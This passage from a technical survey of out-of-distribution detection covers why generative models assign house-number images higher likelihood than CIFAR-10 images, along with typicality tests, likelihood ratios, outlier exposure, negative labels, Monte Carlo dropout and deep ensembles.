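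where the last term measures how much the transformation stretches the space around x. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and gives only an approximate density. All three learn by raising the likelihood of the training images, which is the density the model assigns to them.

### Higher likelihood for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that these models can fail badly at filtering out-of-distribution inputs. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 test images and for SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). They repeated the test with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and MNIST digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower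 numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 pixel values, so a log-likelihood gap of about one bit per value makes the density of a typical SVHN image roughly 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) report an AUROC below 0.10 for likelihood in this setting, far worse than guessing.

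PixelCNN and a VAE failed in the same way. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images of the kind they were trained on. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and stopping early wouldn't have either, because the gap was present throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The failure didn't occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

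Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple pixel statistics. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The same effect appears in a one-dimensional Gaussian model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose log density is a constant minus x²/2. Data that match the model have an average x² of 1, so their average log density is 0.5 below the peak. Data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 have an average x² of 0.25, so their average log density is only 0.125 below the peak. The narrower data get the higher likelihood even though the model fits the wider data perfectly.

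"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" derives an approximate formula for a simplified version of Glow, in which the dataset whose pixel values vary less gets the higher likelihood, whatever weights the network has learned. The paper calls the approximation crude, but it agrees with the paper's other observations. ImageNet pixels vary the most, and a model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images than to ImageNet images. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which makes them vary less, also raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

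A more general result, which Kim and Yoon take from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022), holds for any density model. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of unfamiliar ones, and p_θ the model. Then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

The left side is the average advantage of familiar inputs, which must be positive for detection to work. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a nonnegative measure of the mismatch between two distributions. H is entropy, which is larger for more spread-out data. A perfect model makes KL(P‖p_θ) zero, but the right side is still negative if familiar inputs have much higher entropy than unfamiliar ones. Photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than house numbers, so a good model of photographs can easily rank house numbers higher.

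Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. Glow's AUROC rose to nearly 1 when the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. In practice nobody knows which inputs are unfamiliar, so their method adds noise to every input, and more of it to images that a pretrained network scores as less similar to the training data. The method worked about as well when Glow received only the noise, without the image. The detection therefore seems to come from the pretrained network's similarity measure rather than from the density model.

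### Density and typicality

Density is probability per unit of volume, so inputs from a high-density region can still be rare if the region is small. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all the probability can lie where the density is comparatively low.

In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian where each coordinate independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the centre is the densest point. But the squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so the sum is close to 1,000 and the distance is close to √1,000, or about 31.6. Around 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre. The density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e^500, but the volume of a thin shell grows in proportion to r^999, which more than offsets the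 lower density. An input at the centre would therefore have the highest possible density and still be an extreme outlier.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are in the same position as the centre of this Gaussian. As evidence, they point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything resembling a house number, despite the high density it assigns to them. A detector should then check whether an input belongs to the typical set, the inputs whose log density is close to the average for the distribution. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

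| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. The test flags the batch if this number is too large, so it catches densities that are suspiciously high as well as those that are too low. In the Gaussian example, a single point at the centre gets a value of about 500 and a point 31.6 away gets about 0.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and all batches of ten, while flagging only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But a deployed classifier usually has to judge one image at a time and can't assume that the next nine come from the same source. The test also fails when in-distribution and out-of-distribution images have overlapping likelihoods. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peaked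 at nearly the same value, which made reliable detection impossible.

### Whether a better density model would help

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure is due to poor models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which a single Gaussian, fitted to data that lie away from zero, peaks at zero. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, report that Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) also blame estimation error rather than typicality. By contrast, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a more general typicality test worked well on the usual benchmarks, and concluded that failures of the likelihood do not prove that the model is wrong. Both explanations may be partly right, but better density models could be expected to solve the problem only if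 estimation error were the only cause.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density model would not be enough to detect outliers reliably, because density depends on how the input is represented. If x has density p(x) and f is a reversible change of representation, then in one dimension f(x) has density p(x)/|f′(x)|. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the outlier. If we record x² instead, the derivative is 2x, so every value has density 1 and nothing looks unusual, although the objects and the information about them are the same. A typicality test can't find outliers in the new representation either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a transformation that makes the density uniform exists for a broad range of distributions, and that other transformations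 can give each point any chosen density.

Using the standard pixel format rather than one of these strange encodings is itself an assumption about which differences between photographs matter. Le Lan and Dinh argue that users should state such assumptions openly. The failure on house numbers suggests that pixels are a poor choice for detecting new classes.

Bomatter and colleagues studied the same failure in modern flow models and found that typicality tests still have biases inherited from the likelihood. Their own detector, which does not use the likelihood, runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, then tests whether the thousands of resulting numbers look like independent draws from a Gaussian. They also warn that image preparation can make a detector appear to work when it does not. An earlier detector distinguished CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when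 its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images, which blurs them, but with an AUROC of 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution images instead.

### Likelihood ratios

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed another fix, developed for identifying bacteria from DNA. A classifier of DNA fragments will encounter unknown species, since by some estimates 60–80% of sequences belong to bacteria not yet discovered. The researchers found that a fragment's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which does little to identify the species. Similarly, in Fashion-MNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. MNIST digits are mostly black, and black pixels are easy to predict.

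Their method treats each input as a background part and a meaningful part, assumes the two are independent, and then tries to cancel the background.

1. Train a density model p_θ on the familiar data as usual.
2. Change a random share of the positions in the training inputs, typically 10–20%, to other values. This destroys much of the meaningful structure but largely preserves the general statistics.
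3. Train a second model p_θ0, the background model, on the altered inputs.
4. Score each input by LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ0(x), and flag those with low scores.

Suppose a picture of a shirt has a log-likelihood of −1,500 under the main model and −1,700 under the background model, while a digit has −900 under both. The shirt's ratio score is 200 and the digit's is 0, even though the digit has the higher likelihood. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and it measures how much the structure of clothing helps to predict the picture, which is very little for a digit.

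With a PixelCNN++ model, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gain on bacteria was much smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues trained on ten classes and tested on 60 discovered after 2016. Many of the new classes are close relatives of the training classes, and these near-OOD inputs remained difficult. Genetically more distant classes were easier to detect. The ratio still beat the classifier scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, which was close to chance at 0.525.

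Correcting the likelihood can also make detection worse for some inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several corrections for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for MNIST from 0.165 to 0.864 but lowered it for house numbers from 0.998 to 0.546. A correction based on how far an image can be compressed raised the AUROC for MNIST to 0.932 but lowered it for random noise from 1.000 to 0.490. Noise compresses badly, so this correction cancels the low likelihood that would have marked it as out-of-distribution.

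Ren and colleagues also had to choose what share of positions to alter. They tuned it on other outliers, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images when the test outliers were house numbers. This is fairer than tuning on the test outliers themselves, as ODIN did, but it still requires guessing what outliers will arrive. In any case, a density is not the probability that an input is OOD, which also depends on the other sources the input could have come from.

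### Outlier exposure

One way to give a detector assumptions about unfamiliar inputs is to train it on examples of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on a large, varied collection of outliers in addition to the usual labelled data. This is meant to teach the network general signs of unfamiliarity that also apply to outliers it has never encountered.

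For a classifier with k classes, where f_c(x) is the softmax probability of class c, training minimises

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x′)].

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over familiar images x with correct labels y. It is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term is an average over the outliers x′ and is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/k. The number λ is the weight of the second term, set to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

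For a cat-dog network, an outlier with predicted probabilities of 50% and 50% contributes 0.69 to the second average, and one with 99% and 1% contributes 2.31. Training therefore pushes the predicted probabilities for outliers towards 50%. The detector at test time is still MSP.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for CIFAR and SVHN classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They used ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, for TinyImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes), and Wikipedia for text classifiers. To keep test images out of training, they removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and the standard thousand-class ImageNet images from ImageNet-22K. They chose λ using artificial outliers such as scrambled and colour-inverted training images.

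The method improved the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.649 to 0.922 on TinyImageNet. For a classifier of film reviews, it rose from 0.616 to 0.893. On CIFAR-10, a detector set to catch 95% of outliers flagged 9.5% of familiar images, down from 34.9%. The classifier's error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, and was 4.26% when the network trained with outliers from the start. However, exposure to outliers can reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

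Outlier exposure also works on density models, with a different second term. For PixelCNN++, Hendrycks and colleagues used

max{0, N + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)},

where N is the number of pixels and nll is the negative log-likelihood. The loss is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the familiar image by at least one unit per pixel. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758. That is a large repair, but plain MSP from an ordinary classifier, with no outliers in training, had already reached 0.918.

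### Transfer to other kinds of outlier

Outlier exposure is useful only if it works on outliers unlike those used in training. The table shows selected results on this from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Classifier trained on | Exposed to | Test outliers | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | Icons and emojis | 0.964 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | SVHN | 0.918 | 0.984 |
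| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet-22K | Other ImageNet classes | 0.728 | 0.979 |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet-22K | Random black-and-white-style noise | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

Training on example outliers can clearly improve detection of outliers unlike the examples. A house-number classifier exposed to web photographs became better at detecting emojis, which look nothing like photographs. But exposure barely helped CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 or scene classifiers tested on new kinds of scene, and MSP most needed improvement in these near-OOD cases. The TinyImageNet network also still had difficulty detecting noise.

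The success on other ImageNet classes is impressive, but 22,000 classes cover most kinds of everyday object. Although the test images were new to the network, it had probably seen classes closely related to theirs. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments how much of the gain comes from general signs of unfamiliarity and how much from having learned what most other things look like.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Using 50,000 of the web images worked nearly as well as using the full collection, but using CIFAR-10 as the exposure set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. The outliers also need to somewhat resemble the familiar data. In the text experiments, detection improved when Hendrycks and colleagues edited the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training text. Without those edits, the network could tell the two apart by superficial differences. But giving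 more weight to difficult outliers made noise slightly harder to detect.

### An extra class and synthetic outliers

Another way to use outliers is to add a "none of the above" class to the network and give the outliers that label. Training is otherwise unchanged. A network that classifies cats and dogs then has three logits, and the softmax can put probability on "neither". The detector uses either the probability of the extra class or the highest probability among the real classes.

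Adding an extra class for outliers has generally done somewhat worse than training towards equal probabilities. Ren and colleagues compared the two using randomly altered training images as the outliers. With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the test outliers, the AUROC was 0.734 for plain MSP, 0.877 with an extra class and 0.904 with equal probabilities. On bacteria, the figures were 0.634, 0.652 and 0.669. Hendrycks and colleagues also found the extra class less competitive, even with real outliers. This may be because outliers have little in common, so a network can learn to recognise the ones it was trained on and still assign a new one to a real class. Ren and colleagues also trained a network only to tell familiar images from altered ones. It did worse than chance on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.455, because it had learned to detect the alterations, which the digits did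 not have.

Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding noise to training images, the simplest way to make them, did not help because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. Another approach trains the classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces artificial images. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* explains that the classifier must assign equal probabilities to all classes on these images, which encourages the GAN to produce images at the edge of the training distribution. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR-10 without tuning it for each kind of outlier, the AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.896. Adding real outliers raised it to 0.972.

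Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, create outliers from features instead of pixels. They take the features h₁ and h₂ of two images from different classes and mix them:

h_ood = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂,

where λ is now a random number between 0 and 1. A small additional part of the network learns that such mixtures should have shorter feature vectors than real images, while the main classifier keeps its ordinary loss. This is meant to avoid two weaknesses that they see in outlier exposure, the mismatch between collected outliers and those that arrive later, and the possible loss of accuracy. They report better detection than post-hoc methods and results competitive with outlier exposure. The method assumes that difficult outliers lie between the trained classes. That may suit a fox, which resembles both cats and dogs, but a new class can also differ from the trained ones in a direction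 of its own.

### Names of absent classes

With vision-language models, people can describe outliers in words instead of collecting pictures of them. These models, of which CLIP is the best known, learn from images paired with text. They turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the text fits the image. To classify an image as a cat or a dog, the model compares the image's embedding with those of the words "cat" and "dog" and picks the better match.

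Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced NegLabel, which also compares the image with a large number of names of other things, the negative labels. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the score in two steps. The match between an image x and a label t is

a(x, t) = exp(h(x)·t / τ),

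where h(x) and t are embeddings scaled to length one, their product is the cosine similarity, and the temperature τ is 0.01. The familiarity score is the share of the total match that belongs to the C trained classes rather than the M negative labels:

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, t̂_m)).

Suppose a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog", 0.22 to "cat", 0.30 to "fox" and 0.10 to "aeroplane". With "fox" and "aeroplane" as negative labels, the score is about 0.007, and the detector flags the picture. With only "aeroplane", the score is above 0.999. The low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in the score, so including or omitting a single well-chosen name can decide the result.

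This is similar to the "none of the above" class, but it uses thousands of named alternatives instead of one vague category and doesn't require training on pictures of them. It also changes what "unfamiliar" means. CLIP's training data very likely included foxes, so the fox is unfamiliar only relative to the user's list of classes.

The main difficulty is therefore choosing the names. NegLabel takes candidates from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keeps those least similar to the trained class names. This reduces the risk that a real dog will match a negative label, but it could also discard "fox", the name needed for a near-OOD input. EOE, introduced in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), prompts a language model for plausible outliers given the trained classes. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, EOE keeps the idea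 behind the NegLabel score and adds a penalty term. *NegAS* (2026), which extends negative labels to locating objects within images, combines the two approaches. It uses a language model to propose names, then keeps those least similar to the known classes. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such selection rules often misjudge how words are related, and proposes a statistical correction for labels that do not belong among the negatives.

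## Disagreement among models: Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Outlier exposure and negative labels require someone to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Comparing several classifiers avoids this guess. If networks that all fit the training data classify a new picture differently, the data do not determine its label. For example, training on photographs of cats and dogs largely determines how a network classifies a typical dog, but not how it classifies a fox. Ten networks trained on the same photographs may therefore split between "cat" and "dog" when shown a fox.

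### Averaging over the networks that fit

Bayesian statistics makes this idea exact. Let w stand for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. The prior p(w) describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior,

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Π_n p(y_n | x_n, w),

where x_n and y_n are the nth training input and its label. Weights have a high posterior probability if they were plausible to begin with and give high probabilities to the correct training labels. The prediction for a new input x is an average over all settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

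p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. An ordinary network uses only the one setting of the weights that training happened to reach. Epistemic uncertainty about x is the variation in the prediction p(y | x, w) as w ranges over the posterior. In their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

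Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights. Practical methods replace it with an average over a few settings w₁, …, w_T:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, w_t).

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles differ in how they find these settings.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and its maximum for two classes is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

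H(E_w[p(y | x, w)]) = E_w[H(p(y | x, w))] + I(y; w | x, D).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, E_w[H], is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions and is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, I, is how much knowing the right weights would tell us about the label, and is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used a split of this kind to decide which new data points to collect.

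The table applies the formula to pairs of cat-dog networks. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of dog and cat.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

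The top row could come from the photograph taken in near-darkness, where the outline is ambiguous and both networks are uncertain. The middle row could come from a fox that one network confidently classifies as a dog and the other as a cat. The averaged prediction has an MSP of 0.5 in both cases, so MSP does not distinguish them, but mutual information does. The bottom row is the result one would hope for with an ordinary dog, but a fox would also produce it if both networks happened to classify it as a dog, so agreement does not prove that an input is familiar.

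For networks that predict a number, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, the variance of the means is the epistemic part, and their sum is the total variance. If two networks predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another.

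### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units in a network to zero at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of units. People normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on.

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
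2. Run each new input through the network T times, switching off a new random set of units each time.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Use the variation among the T outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

Each random set of switched-off units, or mask, defines a slightly different network. Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), treats a single mask, applied to every input, as one function drawn from the posterior. The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, and the T passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani found that about ten passes gave reasonable estimates.

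In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits classified twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. Across 100 passes, the softmax outputs for the middle images varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass could therefore have given a confident 5, but comparing the passes showed that the answer depended on which units dropout had turned off.

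In another experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested how they extrapolated. At a point far from the data, the ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout both predicted senseless values, but only dropout gave a wide margin of error. This margin kept growing with distance in a network of ReLUs but stayed bounded in a network of tanh units, whose outputs level off. For the tanh network, Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the margin visible. The method's uncertainty estimates far from the data thus depend on the type of unit as well as on the data.

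They also tested dropout on ten standard datasets for predicting numerical quantities, such as house prices and concrete strength. On all ten, dropout gave the held-out data a higher likelihood than two more specialised Bayesian methods did. On Boston house prices, for example, its average log-likelihood was −2.46, against −2.57 and −2.90 for the other two.

### From dropout to an approximate posterior

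Gal and Ghahramani justified the method with variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. It starts with a family of simpler distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This amounts to minimising

−∫ q(w) log p(Y | X, w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)),

where X and Y are all the training inputs and labels. The integral is small when weights drawn from q predict the labels well. The KL term is small when q stays close to the prior.

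In their family, each layer's weight matrix W has the form

W = M · diag(z),

where M is an ordinary matrix of learned numbers and z is a list of random zeros and ones. Each entry of z is 1 with a fixed probability p. A zero deletes one column of M, which has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it.

Minimising the expression is equivalent to ordinary dropout training. Drawing one random mask for each training example, as dropout already does, gives an estimate of the integral. With a Gaussian prior, the KL term is approximately a penalty on the squared entries of M, which is weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore fits the approximate posterior, and the random passes draw samples from it. Gal and Ghahramani describe the underlying Bayesian model as a deep Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to functions rather than to weights.

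The argument has several conditions. The network must apply dropout before every layer of weights, which is not how people usually use it in image classifiers. Even the digit network in the rotation experiment had dropout before its last layer only. The strength of the weight decay, λ, also has to match the assumed noise and prior:

λ = p·l² / (2Nτ),

where N is the number of training examples, τ is the inverse of the noise variance and l is a setting of the prior. Finally, the best member of the family may still be a poor match for the posterior, and most of the later criticism concerns this last condition.

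### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions need not. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states as a lemma that copying every training example any number of times does not change the distribution of dropout predictions. A Bayesian would treat the copies as new evidence and become more certain.

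Even in a very simple network, the spread of predictions under dropout depends on the dropout rate and the size of the network, but not on the amount of data. Suppose a network has a single weight θ, outputs θ, and has to predict a quantity that averages 10. Dropout switches the weight off in half of the passes, and those passes output 0 whatever θ is. Training with squared error therefore sets θ to 10. The network outputs 10 half the time and 0 half the time, with a standard deviation of 5, whether it had ten training examples or ten million. If the prediction were the sum of 100 such units trained the same way, the standard deviation would be about 1.

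An exact Bayesian calculation gives a very different result. If single observations have a standard deviation of 5 and the prior for θ has a standard deviation of 10, the posterior standard deviation falls from 4.5 after one observation to 0.5 after a hundred.

Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, since real datasets don't consist of copies. It also assumes a fixed amount of weight decay, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula lowers λ as N grows. Lowering λ doesn't fix the method, however, because the one-weight network had no weight decay and its spread still did not shrink.

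A better reply is to adjust the dropout rate to the data. Gal's thesis includes a procedure for this, and a later variant called concrete dropout learns the rate during training. Osband and colleagues accept that adjusting the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but point out that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close the result is to exact inference.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not need a correct posterior. The expected squared error of a dropout network equals the squared error of its average prediction plus the variance of its predictions, so training pushes the variance down wherever there are data. A large enough network can make its predictions fairly stable on familiar inputs, but training does not control the variance elsewhere. A network trained on dogs but not foxes can therefore show higher variance on a fox than on a dog, even if that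 variance is a poor estimate of the posterior variance.

### Whether dropout is Bayesian at all

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identifies a gap in the derivation. Under the approximate posterior q, every weight is either exactly zero or exactly its learned value, but the true posterior is continuous and gives any such finite set of values probability zero. The KL divergence between the two is therefore undefined, so dropout training cannot be minimising it. The paper partly repairs the derivation by proving that the original workarounds, such as adding a little noise to the weights, all lead in the limit to the same well-defined objective, called the quasi-KL divergence. It also concludes that a related method, which multiplies units by Gaussian noise, has no standard Bayesian interpretation, because its prior generally produces a "posterior" with infinite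 total probability.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method essentially non-Bayesian. They tested it on a problem with ten weights, where the exact posterior is known. Switching each weight on or off allows 1,024 different networks, none of which was the true one, so dropout gave the true network zero probability. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a simple Gaussian approximation and 0.8 for a more flexible one. Gal and Ghahramani had described their approximate posterior as having many separate peaks, which could suit a problem with many solutions. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that these peaks come from the method, not the data, because they always lie at the learned weights and at copies of them with some entries set to zero, even when the true posterior has only one peak.

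They suggest another reading, in which dropout changes the Bayesian model by adding a random switch to each weight. Training finds a single best value for each weight but never updates the switch probabilities, which the user chose in advance. This explains why the spread responds so little to the amount of data.

Any method that uses a finite number of networks has an infinite KL divergence, including deep ensembles, which usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. A method can therefore fail to be Bayesian in this sense and still be useful. A more practical weakness of dropout, which Gillis and Trappenberg mention, is that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training constrains the network and how uncertain the network appears, so a rate that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

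### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks separately to obtain different models.

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Give M networks different random starting weights, with M = 5 as the recommended default.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, presenting the examples in a different random order.
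4. Average their predicted probabilities: p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m).

A scoring rule rates a predicted probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. Suppose 70% of the pictures of a certain kind show dogs. The logarithmic score is the log of the probability given to the actual outcome. With this score, a forecast of 70% averages −0.61, which is better than −0.76 for 90% or −1.39 for 99%. If the score were simply the probability given to the outcome, the best forecast would be 100%, and training would reward overconfidence. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithmic score, so most classifiers are already trained with a proper scoring rule.

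Networks that predict numbers usually don't, because squared error takes no account of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had these networks output a variance σ² as well as a mean μ, and minimised

(log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

A network can lower the second term by predicting a large variance, but this raises the first term. The loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error.

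The original recipe also included an optional step called adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples with small changes chosen to raise the loss. This helped on handwritten digits but made little difference on house numbers when the ensemble had several networks. Later users have often left it out.

Older ensembles of decision trees usually train each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made neural networks perform worse, and that random starting weights and random ordering of the data produced enough variety without it.

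On ImageNet, each network added to the ensemble improved both the error rate and the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better), but by less than the one before.

| Networks in the ensemble | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Networks trained on handwritten digits were also tested on notMNIST letters. As the number of networks in the ensemble grew, the entropy of its predictions on letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy close to zero, meaning near-total confidence in a wrong answer. Networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same difference. The ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. This is an error when the goal is to detect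 new classes, and adding networks is unlikely to fix it, because any network trained on digits will tend to classify a vertical stroke as a 1.

The comparison with dropout uses the same number of predictions for both methods, but an ensemble of five needs five times the training, memory and storage of a single network, while Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores only one. Still, ensembles became the standard that other methods try to match. Gillis and Trappenberg cite several independent benchmarks in which ensembles beat approximate Bayesian methods, including on shifted data.

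### Why separately trained networks differ

Random starting weights are enough to make the networks learn different functions, even though they all see the same data and minimise the same loss. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why in *Deep Ensembles*.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower its loss, and many different settings of the weights give a low loss. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and found that the weights of any two were essentially unrelated, with a cosine similarity near zero. But networks with different weights can still compute the same function, because swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights without changing the output. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted how often the networks predicted different classes for the same image. Networks from different starting points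 disagreed far more often than networks saved at different moments of one training run.

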